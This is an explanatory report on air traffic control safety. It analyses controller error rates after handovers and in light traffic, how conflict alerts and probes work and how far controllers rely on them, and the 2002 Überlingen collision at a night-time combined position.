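The researchers found that a change in demand did not necessarily affect performance, even when workload and fatigue had risen. On this evidence, controllers do not reliably perform worse at a given load after a rise in demand than after a fall. They may have compensated by trying harder, which would have left them less capacity for an emergency.

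The result is only weak evidence that changes in load are safe. The simulation measured how efficiently participants handled traffic, and a controller can be efficient while missing a conflict. Losses of separation are also so rare that a 90-minute exercise would seldom produce one unless the researchers arranged it.

A second simulation used the same two patterns of demand, with each participant working both, and added two levels of automation. Edwards, Martin and colleagues, in *Exploring the influence of levels of automation and variation in task demand*, found that the relationship between workload and performance varied with both the direction of the change in demand and the level of automation. How busy controllers say they feel may therefore be a poor indication of how well they are performing, unless their supervisor also knows what traffic was like over the last half-hour.

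### Errors in the first half-hour at a position

The error records contain much more information about controllers who have just taken over a position than about sudden rises in traffic. *The Role of Shift Work and Fatigue in Air Traffic Control* (Della Rocco, Cruz and Clemens, 1999) examined 3,222 errors and deviations at US en route centres and approach facilities from 1988 to early 1994. Of these, 46 percent happened within the first 30 minutes at a position, with the most in the first 15 minutes. In 47 percent of cases, the controller had come from a break.

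Later figures are much the same. Lowry and colleagues reported in 2005 that each of the first three ten-minute intervals accounted for about 15 to 18 percent of errors, with similar results for centres, approach facilities and towers. The FAA tried for years to reduce these early errors by improving the briefing for incoming controllers, but the first ten minutes still had more errors than any other interval.

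A high number of errors soon after controllers take over does not by itself show that they are more likely to make errors then, because every session includes its first ten minutes but only some sessions last an hour. Counts of errors in light traffic have the same base-rate problem.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there are 20,000 sessions, half lasting 30 minutes and half lasting 90, and the risk is always one error per 10,000 hours. All 20,000 sessions include the first 30 minutes, which adds up to 10,000 hours of work. The 10,000 longer sessions continue for another 60 minutes, which adds another 10,000 hours. We would expect one error in each period, so half of the errors would happen in the first 30 minutes even though the risk was no higher then.

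The high proportion of errors after breaks has the same problem, since most sessions may follow a break anyway.

### What happens after correcting for exposure

For years, labour agreements prevented the FAA from releasing data on how long controllers stayed at a position when no error occurred. Bailey eventually obtained these data for 2006 from the six en route centres with the most errors that year. The data covered 1,397,206 sessions and 290 errors by radar controllers.

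It might seem reasonable to compare the number of errors in each ten-minute interval with the number of sessions that ended in it. The first interval had more errors than any other, while sessions most often ended between 40 and 50 minutes, which makes the start look unusually dangerous. But a controller who leaves after 50 minutes has also worked all the earlier intervals. Bailey's index therefore divides the errors in each interval by the number of controllers who were still at the position when it began:

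$$\text{index}_m = \frac{E_m}{\sum_{i=m}^{13} S_i},$$

where $E_m$ is the number of errors in interval $m$, and $S_i$ is the number of sessions that ended in interval $i$. The thirteenth interval includes everything after two hours.

Grouping Bailey's intervals gives the following results:

| Minutes at the position | Errors | Share of errors | Share of exposure | Errors per 100,000 ten-minute intervals |
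|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 145 | 50% | 48% | 3.8 |
| 30–60 | 85 | 29% | 33% | 3.3 |
| 60–90 | 47 | 16% | 14% | 4.1 |
| More than 90 | 13 | 4% | 5% | 3.5 |

Half of the errors happened in the first 30 minutes, which also accounted for about half of the time worked. The small difference between the two shares disappears if we count controllers who left partway through an interval as having worked half of it.

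Bailey thought that a small problem with handovers might remain, because the index fell from 0.004 percent in the first ten minutes to 0.003 percent in the next ten. If faulty handovers explained that drop, they would account for about 14 of the 52 errors in the first interval. But most of the drop comes from rounding. The unrounded figures are 3.7 and 3.4 errors per 100,000, a difference of only four or five errors. The index also rose to 4.3 in the third interval, which a handover problem would not explain.

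Bailey also noticed a peak between 60 and 80 minutes and suggested that it could be a sign of mental fatigue, but warned that the data were insufficient to show this. The peak was highest from 60 to 70 minutes, with 26 errors, compared with about 19 expected if the risk were constant. A count that high would happen by chance about 6 percent of the time in any one interval, and there were 13 intervals. The differences among all 13 are no larger than we would expect if the risk never changed.

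These data rule out a large increase in risk at the start of a session but not a moderate one. With only 52 errors in the first ten minutes, the true risk could plausibly be from 25 percent lower to nearly 40 percent higher than in the rest of the session. A ten-minute average could also hide a spike in the first two or three minutes.

The index doesn't adjust for traffic, either. If controllers usually take over when a sector is quiet, we would expect fewer errors than average in their first minutes. An average number would then mean they were making more errors than usual for that amount of traffic.

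### What goes wrong in a handover

Under FAA rules, the handover of a position has four steps. The incoming controller first studies the sector. The outgoing controller then gives a recorded briefing from a checklist, including any aircraft in holding patterns and agreements with other positions. Next, the incoming controller takes responsibility. Finally, the outgoing controller stays to watch, generally for less than 30 seconds.

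Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough (2008), in *En Route Operational Errors*, argue that a complete briefing is necessary but not enough. They use a model from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, in which the incoming controller also has to work out what the outgoing controller was planning. For example, the outgoing controller may have left two aircraft on conflicting paths, intending to turn one of them in a few minutes. An incoming controller who knows the sector well may rely on an intuitive sense of the traffic instead of working out the plan, which makes it easy to miss that the turn is needed.

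Bailey and colleagues examined 1,965 en route errors from June 2001 to June 2004. Investigators had named the handover briefing as a cause in 455 of them, or 23 percent, compared with 5 percent in the earlier records that Della Rocco and colleagues used.

The higher figure is hard to believe. If poor briefings had caused these errors, most should have happened soon after the handover, but only 21 percent happened in the first ten minutes. Another 12 percent happened 40 to 50 minutes after the handover, when many of the aircraft in the briefing would have left the sector. Experienced controllers and FAA staff told Bailey and colleagues that investigators often recorded any departure from procedure, such as not using the checklist, even when it had nothing to do with the error.

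Only 37 of the 455 reports gave details of what had gone wrong with the briefing. These errors clustered near the start, with just over half in the first ten minutes and about a fifth in the next ten. In nine of the early cases the incoming controller failed to use what they had been told, and a more thorough checklist would not have helped. In another five, the briefing left something out. Handover failures therefore do cause errors, but the well-documented ones make up only about 2 percent of the total.

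Investigators also blamed poor awareness of the radar picture in 70 percent of all the errors. These errors were spread over the session in much the same way as errors in general. We might expect them to be concentrated in the first few minutes if controllers who had just taken over made mistakes because they had not yet built up a picture of the traffic. This is a weak test, though, because the timing of 70 percent of the errors can't be very different from the timing of all of them.

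### When help arrives late

Eight experienced controllers read the written accounts of the 455 errors and found 74 that mentioned the handover. In 61 of these, the handover replaced one controller with another or combined positions or sectors. Controllers usually replaced one another when traffic was light enough to do so safely, and none of the accounts mentioned outside pressure to hurry. This supports the concern that Bailey's index understates the risk to newcomers. Some errors in light traffic may also really be handover errors, because controllers choose quiet periods to change places.

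The other 13 transfers were meant to help a controller who was getting too busy. In eight, a second person took over part of the work, and in five, the sector was split. These are the closest cases in the records to traffic rising faster than a controller can handle. The workload was rising so fast that the controllers had to rush the briefing. Typically, the controller had asked for help too late, or the supervisor had been slow to respond to a request or to order a split without one.

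Eleven of these 13 errors happened between 20 and 50 minutes into the session, and none between 10 and 20 minutes. We would expect this timing if the controller had started in manageable traffic that then built up. It also shows why time at the position is a poor measure of sudden changes in load. Traffic can surge at any point in a session, and an error that a surge causes 40 minutes into the session looks the same in Bailey's index as one in steady traffic.

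Thirteen cases are too few to show how often late help causes errors. The search also covered only reports in which investigators named the briefing as a cause. A controller who never asked for help would have had no one to brief, so the search could have missed the worst delays.

A direct test of whether a rise in traffic contributes to errors would compare the number of aircraft in the half-hour before each error with the number in the half-hour before error-free moments when traffic was equally heavy. If errors followed a rise more often, the rise itself would be part of the danger. The centres' computers could supply the aircraft counts, as they did for Murphy.

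## Whether controllers rely too much on conflict alerts and conflict probes

Conflict alerts and conflict probes exist to catch conflicts that a controller has overlooked. They should help most when the controller's attention has drifted, but they could also contribute to that drift. A controller who expects the computer to find every conflict has less reason to keep searching a display with little traffic.

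### How a conflict alert projects radar tracks

A conflict alert uses radar tracks, which show where each aircraft has been and how fast it is moving. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), a study for the FAA, describes the calculation. Designers choose a minimum safe distance and a look-ahead time of about two minutes. The computer projects each aircraft's position over that time and calculates the distance between aircraft at each projected position. If any pair would be at or below the minimum distance, the computer alerts the controller.

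Let $\mathbf{r}$ be the horizontal position of one aircraft relative to another and $\mathbf{v}$ its relative velocity. If both keep flying straight, the horizontal distance between them after time $t$ will be

$$d(t) = |\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{v}t|.$$

The computer checks whether this distance and the projected vertical gap will both be too small at any moment within the look-ahead time. If two jets were flying head-on at the same altitude and closing at 16 nautical miles a minute, they would lose separation and then meet about 19 seconds later unless somebody acted. With a five-mile minimum and a two-minute look-ahead, the alert would start when they were 37 miles apart, two minutes before they lost separation.

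In those two minutes, the controller has to notice the alert, read the labels, choose a solution and radio the pilot, who must then acknowledge the instruction and turn or climb. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that this takes at least 20 seconds, and probably longer.

Most of the alert's weaknesses come from projecting an aircraft's current motion. Suppose an aircraft cleared to 23,000 feet is climbing through 21,500 feet at 2,000 feet a minute, and another aircraft is crossing above it at 24,000 feet. The pilot will level off in 45 seconds, 1,000 feet below the other aircraft. But the US alerts in the study did not use the flight plan, so a similar program would project the climb through 24,000 feet and could give a false alert.

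A shorter look-ahead time would prevent some of these false alerts, but more of the true ones would come too late. Some late alerts are unavoidable, because aircraft can lose separation almost at once, for example when two are landing on closely spaced parallel runways and one suddenly turns towards the other. The alert can also fail for technical reasons, as at Zurich on the night of the 2002 Überlingen collision, when maintenance work had degraded it.

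### How a conflict probe compares planned paths

A conflict probe predicts each aircraft's position and altitude over time from its flight-plan route, cleared altitude, expected speed and climb rate, and the forecast winds. It then compares the predicted paths and lists any pairs of aircraft that would come too close. The FAA's User Request Evaluation Tool, an early probe, predicted conflicts up to about 20 minutes ahead. Controllers could also use it to test a change of route or altitude before giving the pilot a clearance.

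Predictions this far ahead are less certain. Errors in the wind forecast make trajectory predictions less accurate, as Hunt (2013) explains in *The Impact of Trajectory Prediction Uncertainty on Reliance Strategy and Trust Attitude*. If a tailwind is 10 knots stronger than forecast, an aircraft will be 2.5 miles ahead of its predicted position after 15 minutes, which is half the separation minimum. Designers can add a safety margin, but widening it produces more false alerts and narrowing it produces more missed conflicts.

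The probe would handle the climbing aircraft correctly because the trajectory it uses includes the level-off at 23,000 feet. But if the pilot had misheard the clearance and kept climbing, the probe would at first show no conflict, while the conflict alert could detect one from the climb. A clear probe display means only that the plans are compatible, so the controller still has to check that pilots are following them. Missed readbacks, which leave the controller with the wrong plan, were among the causes of the more severe errors in Rodgers and Nye's files.

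### Why alerts may be less trustworthy in light traffic

Even an accurate system can produce mostly false alerts if real conflicts are rare. In an invented example, suppose that a system gives an alert for 95 percent of the pairs that are in conflict and 2 percent of those that are safe. If a fraction $q$ of all pairs are in conflict, the share of alerts that are true is

$$\frac{0.95q}{0.95q + 0.02(1-q)}.$$

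Now suppose that 4 percent of pairs conflict in a busy sector and 0.5 percent in a quiet one:

| Per 10,000 pairs | Busy sector | Quiet sector |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | 400 | 50 |
| True alerts | 380 | 47.5 |
| False alerts | 192 | 199 |
| Conflicts missed | 20 | 2.5 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 66% | 19% |

The system distinguishes conflicts from safe pairs of aircraft equally well in both sectors. But two in three of the alerts a controller sees in the busy sector are true, compared with one in five in the quiet sector.

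This result holds only if each pair of aircraft is less likely to conflict, which light traffic does not guarantee. If half the aircraft leave a sector and each remaining pair is as likely to conflict as before, true and false alerts may fall by the same proportion, leaving the share of true alerts unchanged.

The share of alerts that are true should fall in lighter traffic anyway, for two reasons. First, some false alerts come from single aircraft, as when a radar error makes one aircraft appear as two. These should fall in proportion to the number of aircraft, while real conflicts fall in proportion to the number of pairs. Going from 12 aircraft to 4 would cut these false alerts to a third and real conflicts to an eleventh. Second, a controller with time to spare may resolve most real conflicts before an alert is due. The remaining alerts would then be mainly false, and the low share of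 true ones would be a sign of good control.

Overall accuracy does not show any of this. In the invented example, the system classifies about 98 percent of pairs correctly in both sectors, because nearly all pairs are safe and it gives no alert for most of them. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, had this problem when they looked for a standard for judging the FAA's en route conflict probe. The probe exceeded a 65 percent accuracy benchmark from earlier research if safe pairs without alerts counted as successes, but fell short if those pairs were not counted. The share of alerts that are true would mean more to controllers, but the earlier research gave no basis for deciding how high it should be.

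### Compliance and reliance

Controllers can misuse an alert by ignoring it when it sounds or by no longer looking for conflicts when it is silent. Researchers use "compliance" to mean responding to an alert and "reliance" to mean trusting its silence. *Changing approaches to ATM warning and alert systems*, from the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, lists both failures among the hazards of a tool that warns when an aircraft departs from its clearance.

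False alerts mainly discourage compliance, because people learn that alerts are usually false. Misses mainly discourage reliance, because people learn that a conflict can occur without an alert. In the invented quiet sector, four alerts in five are false, but only about one in 3,900 aircraft pairs without an alert is in conflict, compared with about one in 470 in the busy sector. A controller in the quiet sector would therefore learn to doubt alerts and to trust their absence, and could both ignore a real alert and overlook a conflict that the system missed.

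### Whether false alerts make controllers ignore true ones

Accidents first drew attention to whether controllers comply with alerts. Between 2002 and 2006, the NTSB investigated 11 accidents in which it concluded that controllers had missed a conflict alert or low-altitude warning, or had failed to act on it properly. FAA managers asked for the study by Allendoerfer and colleagues after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna in early 2006. These cases show that controllers sometimes miss alerts or fail to act on them properly, but they don't show how often this happens.

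Allendoerfer and colleagues compared computer records with voice recordings for 607 conflict alerts at 5 en route centres and 17 approach facilities and towers. Controllers made no recorded response to 62 percent of the alerts at the centres and 44 percent at the other facilities. None of these alerts led to an operational error, nor did any of the 1,573 conflict alerts in a larger sample.

Many alerts needed no response. At the centres, 52 percent of the aircraft involved in alerts were in special categories, such as military flights in reserved airspace or training flights whose pilots had agreed their manoeuvres with the controller in advance. Nearly a third of the centres' alerts ended within 12 seconds, the time between radar updates. That was too soon for a response to have made a difference, so either the controller had already acted or the conflict had resolved itself.

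Of the 394 aircraft that did receive a response from controllers, 67 percent received it before the alert. Some of the responses may have been routine instructions that happened to solve the problem. But most aircraft received a traffic advisory, in which the controller tells a pilot about another aircraft nearby, and a controller who gives one has clearly seen both aircraft. Of the 357 first advisories, 245 came before the alert.

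When a controller's first response was a control instruction given after the alert, the median delay was 88 seconds. This is based on only 23 cases, but it suggests that controllers often watched the situation develop before changing an aircraft's path.

The researchers estimated that up to 87 percent of conflict alerts at the centres and 81 percent at the other facilities were unnecessary. These figures include alerts that received no response and alerts that came after the controller had already responded. They probably overstate the problem, because a controller who has warned two pilots about each other may still benefit from an alert if the aircraft keep converging. In a later paper on the same data, *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), the researchers counted only alerts without a response as nuisances, which made up 62 percent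 at the centres and 44 percent at the other facilities.

Allendoerfer and colleagues worried that so many unnecessary alerts would teach controllers to ignore real ones. Hospital research gave some support to this concern, including a study in which anaesthetists acted on only 3.4 percent of operating-room alarms. At one air traffic facility, someone had muted the speaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape. But Allendoerfer's data did not show whether unnecessary alerts made controllers slower to respond to real ones.

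In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) tested whether false alerts make controllers complacent about true ones. They used radar tracks from around 497 conflict alerts at five US facilities to work out whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course or altitude, and how long the change took. Of these alerts, 47 percent were false, but facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or late responses, or more losses of separation. Controllers often acted before the alert.

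This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it suggests that controllers can tolerate many false alerts. It is not conclusive, because it covers only five facilities. If each counts as a single data point, only a very strong correlation, of about 0.88 or more, would be statistically significant, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect. It is also not entirely independent of the FAA study, because Christopher Wickens had commented on that team's analysis.

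Controllers may tolerate false conflict alerts better than hospital staff tolerate false alarms because an alert is quick to check. It identifies two aircraft, and a glance at their altitudes and directions is often enough to dismiss it. That tolerance might not hold at much higher false-alert rates. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) examines a system in West African upper airspace that produced 315 short-term conflict alerts in 11 months, or about one a day. The paper warns that controllers may come to disregard alerts if false ones are frequent and sound the same as other alarms.

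### What happens when an aid misses a conflict

Both US studies started from alerts that had sounded, so they could not show whether controllers had stopped looking for conflicts when there was no alert. Experiments can test this by giving people an aid that sometimes fails.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers with and without an aid that detected conflicts. The simulated traffic followed a proposed system called Free Flight, in which pilots choose their own routes and are mainly responsible for avoiding each other, while controllers step in only if separation falls too low. When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and reported less mental effort. In a second experiment the aid was imperfect, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

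This is good evidence that an aid can make professionals worse at finding the conflicts it misses, but it applies less directly to an ordinary sector. Metzger and Parasuraman studied controllers who had given most decisions to pilots and so had fewer reasons to look at each aircraft than a controller who accepts every handoff and assigns every altitude. The result also concerns only one conflict, and some conflicts are harder to see than others.

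Studies of novices have found similar results. General Aviation News (2009) reported an experiment in which Arathi Sethumadhavan trained 72 people to use a simple air traffic simulator with four levels of automation. When the automation failed, those who had used more of it were less able to detect collisions. In another simulation, people with better manual conflict-detection skills intervened faster and more accurately after a failure, although skill explained only part of the difference between people.

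An aid can still reduce the total number of missed conflicts even if it has this effect. Suppose, in another invented example, that controllers find 90 percent of conflicts without an aid, 98 percent when the aid works and only 60 percent when it fails. If it fails on a fraction $f$ of conflicts, they will find

$$0.98(1-f) + 0.60f = 0.98 - 0.38f$$

of all conflicts. This is more than 90 percent as long as the aid fails on fewer than about 21 percent of them.

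If the aid fails on 1 percent of conflicts, controllers will miss 2.4 percent of conflicts instead of 10 percent. But about one in six of those misses will involve a failed aid. Investigators who see only the misses could conclude that the aid had made the sector more dangerous, because the conflicts it helped controllers solve would not appear in the error file.

### When reliance becomes complacency

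Checking a conflict alert or probe takes a controller's attention away from other work, and the more reliable the aid is, the fewer errors each check is likely to find. So we can't call a controller complacent without a standard for how often they should have checked.

A simple model can provide one. Let $k$ be the cost of each check, $\mu$ the number of conflicts per hour that the aid misses, and $h$ the harm from each hour of delay in noticing one. If the controller checks every $T$ hours, the average delay is $T/2$, so the total cost per hour is

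$$C(T) = \frac{k}{T} + \frac{\mu h T}{2}.$$

This cost is lowest when

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2k}{\mu h}}.$$

By this standard, complacency means checking at intervals longer than the best interval, $T^*$. If a new aid misses one-hundredth as many conflicts as the old one, $T^*$ becomes ten times as long. A controller who used to check every 30 seconds and now checks every five minutes may be using the aid sensibly.

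The model treats every minute of delay as equally harmful, but a delay does little harm until there is hardly any time left to act, and then it can be disastrous. The controller therefore has to check often enough to leave time to act, even if the aid almost never fails. The FAA sets a stricter standard than the model, since its error form treated any failure to watch the display constantly as a cause of error.

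In light traffic, the aid has fewer conflicts to miss, which favours checking less often. But a controller with little else to do gives up almost nothing by checking, which favours checking more often. If halving the traffic cuts missed conflicts to a quarter, the best interval between checks doubles, provided each check takes as much away from other work as before. If each check takes away only a quarter as much, the best interval stays the same. Seeing a controller look at a quiet display less often would therefore not prove complacency.

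Allendoerfer and colleagues did not believe that controllers relied too much on safety alerts, though they thought this could become a problem as the tools improved. They found that controllers often acted before an alert, which supports their view for conflicts that set off alerts but offers little evidence about conflicts that the system missed.

### Misuse of conflict alerts in the error records

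Investigators cited misuse of the conflict alert in only 25 of the errors from 1988 to 1991, or about 2 percent. But 13 of the 25, or 52 percent, were moderately severe, compared with 30 percent of all errors. In these 25 errors, the aircraft also came about 0.3 miles closer together horizontally, on average, than in other errors. Investigators also cited the alert in two of the 15 major errors.

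A controller who ignores a true alert loses the last two minutes to act, so it makes sense that these errors would be more severe. The pattern could also come partly from how investigators chose causes. When two aircraft have come very close, the alert has probably been on for some time, and an investigator is more likely to ask why the controller did not respond.

Rodgers does not separate controllers who dismissed an alert from those who waited for one. If a controller stopped watching because the alert was silent, an investigator could record the error as a failure to use the radar display properly, and the controller might not appear among the 25. The small number is therefore better evidence that controllers rarely ignored alerts than that they rarely relied on them too much.

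### Trust in newer tools

Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, is building AI agents that manage aircraft in simulated or real airspace. Such tools could take over more of the controller's decisions. As part of the project, Procter and Rouncefield studied how controllers decide when to trust the tools they already have (*Trustworthy AI*, 2025). They observed training sessions and work in two UK operations rooms, and spoke with instructors and 12 controllers.

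Controllers trusted a tool in some situations and not in others. One said that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool showed around a climbing aircraft were never real, so controllers had to get good at "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another thought that 90 percent of what a tool did was "spot on" but watched it closely in situations where it had misled them before. Procter and Rouncefield call these learned boundaries between reliable and unreliable behaviour "trust contours". They conclude that an imperfect AI tool can still be useful if controllers can recognise when it is likely to be wrong.

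This fits the finding by Wickens and colleagues that controllers cope with many false alerts. But the study describes what controllers said and did with current tools. It did not measure how many conflicts they missed or show that they could learn an AI agent's weaknesses in the same way. False alerts are frequent and easy to see, so controllers get plenty of practice at recognising them. They have much less to learn from when a tool rarely misses a conflict.

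The number of conflicts controllers see limits how quickly they could learn whether their tools are reliable, so those in quiet sectors would take longest. If a tool handles $n$ independent conflicts without a failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about $3/n$. After 300 successes, it could still plausibly fail about once in 100 conflicts. A controller who sees ten conflicts a shift would reach 300 after 30 shifts, but one who sees two a shift would need 150 shifts.

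Controllers can shorten this process by sharing what they know. Procter and Rouncefield found that controllers regularly swapped tips about their tools, and that different teams used the same tool in different ways. They recommend training controllers in the strengths and weaknesses of AI agents, and designing the agents so that controllers can connect an agent's actions with their circumstances. If a software update changes where a tool fails, controllers will have to relearn some of this.

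## The 2002 Überlingen collision and combined positions at night

On 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo jet collided at about 35,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. One controller at the Zurich centre in Switzerland was responsible for both aircraft, and maintenance work had disabled the conflict alert on his display. He was handling only three aircraft, which is light traffic by count. But according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, he was so occupied with one that he noticed too late that the other two were converging.

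### The night shift at Zurich

Two controllers and two assistants were on the night shift. Around 11 pm, the supervisor and the system manager went off duty and left some of their tasks to the controllers. About 15 minutes later, one of the controllers went to rest in a lounge out of earshot, intending to return when traffic picked up in the morning. The roster called for two controllers, but managers had known for years that one of them rested once traffic fell.

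Technicians had just started work on new boundaries for the upper sectors, which required running the radar display in a backup mode. The computer stopped matching new radar targets with their flight plans, and the visual conflict alert stopped working. The remaining controller remembered that the backup mode raised the minimum separation from 5 to 7 nautical miles. He did not realise that he had lost the alert, and the display did not show this.

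The technicians also wanted to switch off the main telephone lines to neighbouring centres. The controller refused at first because he needed them. A few minutes later, the departing system manager asked again and said the lines would be back in about 15 minutes, and the controller agreed. A backup telephone system should have covered the gap, but it developed a fault.

When the second controller left, neither of them knew that a delayed Airbus A320 was on its way to Friedrichshafen, a regional airport on Lake Constance. Zurich had to guide the Airbus in on a separate frequency, from a workstation next to the one that covered the rest of the airspace. The remaining controller rolled his chair between the two. Another system manager and a technical expert were in the room and could have helped, but nobody had told him why they were there.

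### The last six minutes

The cargo jet, a Boeing 757, was climbing to 36,000 feet with the controller's approval. The passenger jet, a Tupolev 154, was already at that altitude. Their paths crossed at right angles. The paper flight strips did not reveal the conflict, because both aircraft were flying more direct routes than the strips showed.

Both aircraft had TCAS, a cockpit system that tracks nearby aircraft without help from the ground. If a collision seems imminent, the two units coordinate so that one crew gets a command to climb and the other to descend.

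| Time before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 min 42 s | The Boeing reaches 36,000 feet |
| 5 min 21 s | The Tupolev's crew make their first call to Zurich, about 64 nautical miles from the Boeing |
| 2 min 8 s | Controllers at the Karlsruhe centre get a conflict alert and soon start trying to phone Zurich |
| 1 min 43 s | Last chance to keep the aircraft properly separated with a normal descent |
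| 50 s | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 s | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 s | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend |
| 32 s | An audible conflict alert sounds in Zurich, but nobody hears it |
| 29 s | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev's crew |
| 13 s | The Boeing's crew report that they are descending, but the controller does not hear them |
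| 0 s | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

For more than three and a half minutes after the Tupolev's first call, a routine instruction from the controller would have solved the conflict. He was concentrating mainly on the Airbus and tried seven times to phone Friedrichshafen about it over the faulty backup system. The two converging aircraft were probably visible on both of his screens for nearly three minutes before they collided, so rolling his chair to the second workstation did not take them out of his sight. Like the students in the filmed Oklahoma experiments, he could have had the conflict in front of him without noticing it.

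The Tupolev's crew had already started to descend on the controller's instruction when TCAS issued a command to climb, and they kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS command to descend. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had issued no commands. In Eurocontrol's simulations, the first TCAS commands would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them.

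The controller could not have known about the TCAS commands. He saw that the Tupolev was descending, considered the problem solved and went back to the Airbus, whose crew had already called him twice. A call from the Airbus then overlapped with the Boeing crew's report that they were descending.

### How merging positions changes the work

Centres close positions as traffic falls, so each controller's traffic falls much less than the total. By day, Zurich could divide its upper airspace alone into as many as four sectors. At night, it put its whole airspace into one. An invented example shows the effect on the number of aircraft per controller:

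| | Aircraft in the airspace | Positions open | Aircraft per controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | 36 | 4 | 9 |
| Late evening | 16 | 2 | 8 |
| Night | 6 | 1 | 6 |

Total traffic falls by 83 percent between the afternoon and the night, but the number of aircraft per controller falls by only a third. Merging positions therefore keeps controllers from having almost nothing to do. It also changes the job in ways the number of aircraft does not measure.

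Combining positions gives the controller more radio frequencies to listen to. Zurich linked the four frequencies for its upper airspace so that pilots on any of them could hear the others and wait their turn. The Airbus's frequency was not linked to these, so its crew and the other pilots sometimes called at the same time. The controller often missed such calls or answered only when a pilot repeated them. He used loudspeakers and table microphones because he couldn't wear a headset while working two radios.

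A controller working combined positions also has to watch a larger area. On a screen 40 centimetres wide, seven miles take up 3.5 centimetres if the map covers 80 miles, but only 1.4 centimetres if it covers 200. The two screens at Zurich had different scales, which the BFU thought could have distorted the controller's judgement of distance. After the same controller was involved in a loss of separation while working alone in May 2001, the centre added a scale bar to its displays, but the backup mode also removed this bar.

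Merging positions can also give one controller tasks that need attention in different ways. The centre's manual required controllers to give undivided attention to an aircraft they were guiding onto its final approach, because even a short delay in giving a heading could ruin the approach. Two aircraft converging at cruising altitude may need no action for several minutes, so a controller can easily put them off to handle an approach that needs a heading now. The BFU concluded that the manual's rule would have required at least two controllers that night.

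The controller had also taken on some of the supervisor's duties. Normally, a supervisor would notice that a controller was becoming overloaded and send for help. At Zurich, the controller had to notice this himself while he was busy. He would then have had to wake or disturb a colleague, which the BFU thought would have been harder than asking someone at a neighbouring sector.

These changes explain how a quiet night can contain short periods of overload. Suppose that each of two positions needs the controller's full attention 5 percent of the time, at random moments. A controller working both would be free of such demands about 90 percent of the time, but would face two at once 0.25 percent of the time, or 9 seconds an hour. If a telephone fault increased one position's share to 50 percent, the overlap would grow to 90 seconds an hour. If each position had its own controller, neither controller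 would have to handle both demands at once.

In *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, the appendices to the BFU's report, the government of Bahrain, where the Boeing's operator was based, asked how to define "low" traffic. It argued that the three aircraft would have required a great deal of attention even without the radar and telephone problems. Counting each frequency separately would have made the load look even lighter, because two aircraft were on one frequency and one was on the other.

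### Counting errors with positions combined

One accident can't show whether combining positions raises the risk. As with errors in light traffic, a count of errors made with positions combined means little without data on how much time facilities spend working that way.

The hours being compared also have to cover the same airspace. Two separate sectors require two hours of controller work per clock hour, while the same sectors merged require one. The merged sector could therefore have twice as many errors per hour of controller work just because it covers twice as much airspace. Comparing errors per clock hour across the whole airspace avoids this problem.

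With the right data, combined positions would be an unusually good test of underload. Merging two sectors changes who is watching the aircraft but not where they fly, so the number of potential conflicts stays the same. Let $K$ be the number of conflicts per hour in the airspace, and $m_S$ and $m_C$ the fractions that controllers fail to resolve when the sectors are separate and combined. The ratio of the error rates is then

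$$\frac{r_C}{r_S} = \frac{K m_C}{K m_S} = \frac{m_C}{m_S}.$$

If four aircraft are too few to hold a controller's attention, merging two sectors of four aircraft each should reduce errors, and the ratio should be below 1. The ratio should be above 1 if the extra frequencies and competing tasks do more harm than the added traffic does good.

Managers merge sectors mainly when traffic is light, so a fair comparison would match separate and combined periods by amount of traffic and time of night. Merging also removes handoffs between the sectors, which controllers can get wrong, so a fall in errors after a merger might come from simpler coordination rather than better attention.

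The error reports in earlier sections do not include these numbers. Bailey and colleagues counted mergers of positions together with ordinary changes of controller, and they studied the transfer rather than the hours of combined work after a merger.

The incidents at Zurich have a similar limitation. Besides the controller's 2001 error, the BFU mentions two near misses that happened while one controller worked a sector alone under the centre's daytime rules. Swiss regulators and accident investigators had raised concerns about these rules, and the centre had replied that controllers commonly worked alone elsewhere. Nobody had done an objective risk assessment. The near misses were a good reason to do one, but they can't establish the risk without a count of the hours controllers worked alone under these rules.

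A more recent incident suggests that switching to a night-time arrangement can itself be hazardous. *Loss of Separation* (2025), an article in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, describes two airliners that came within 247 metres horizontally and 44 feet vertically of each other at Barcelona in April 2022. The airport had just switched from parallel runways to a night-time pair whose paths nearly intersect, and a controller had not reconfigured his position. He cleared one aircraft to land, and the other then received clearance to take off. The error looks more like a result of the changeover than of a long quiet spell.

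The same article says that low workload can cause errors through complacency and that a steep drop in workload can make a controller relax too much. It gives no error rates for either. It also recommends two-person teams because a second controller makes it more likely that someone will catch a mistake.

### Procedures that controllers drop when traffic is light

Light traffic can also make people think a precaution is unnecessary. SKYbrary's *Non-compliance with ATC Procedures in low traffic periods* (2022) reproduces an alert that Eurocontrol published about this in July 2005. An air traffic service provider had reported several cases of controllers "cutting corners" when traffic was light and simple. The controllers knew the procedures and appeared to be in full control.

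According to the alert, controllers may feel safe enough to save time and effort. They may believe that they can watch the traffic continuously, that they will have time to react, that nothing is likely to go wrong, or that a colleague will step in if something does. Other possible causes are unsuitable procedures, pressure to provide a better service, and professional arrogance. Controllers may also get used to skipping steps in heavy traffic "to get the job done" and carry the habit into quiet periods.

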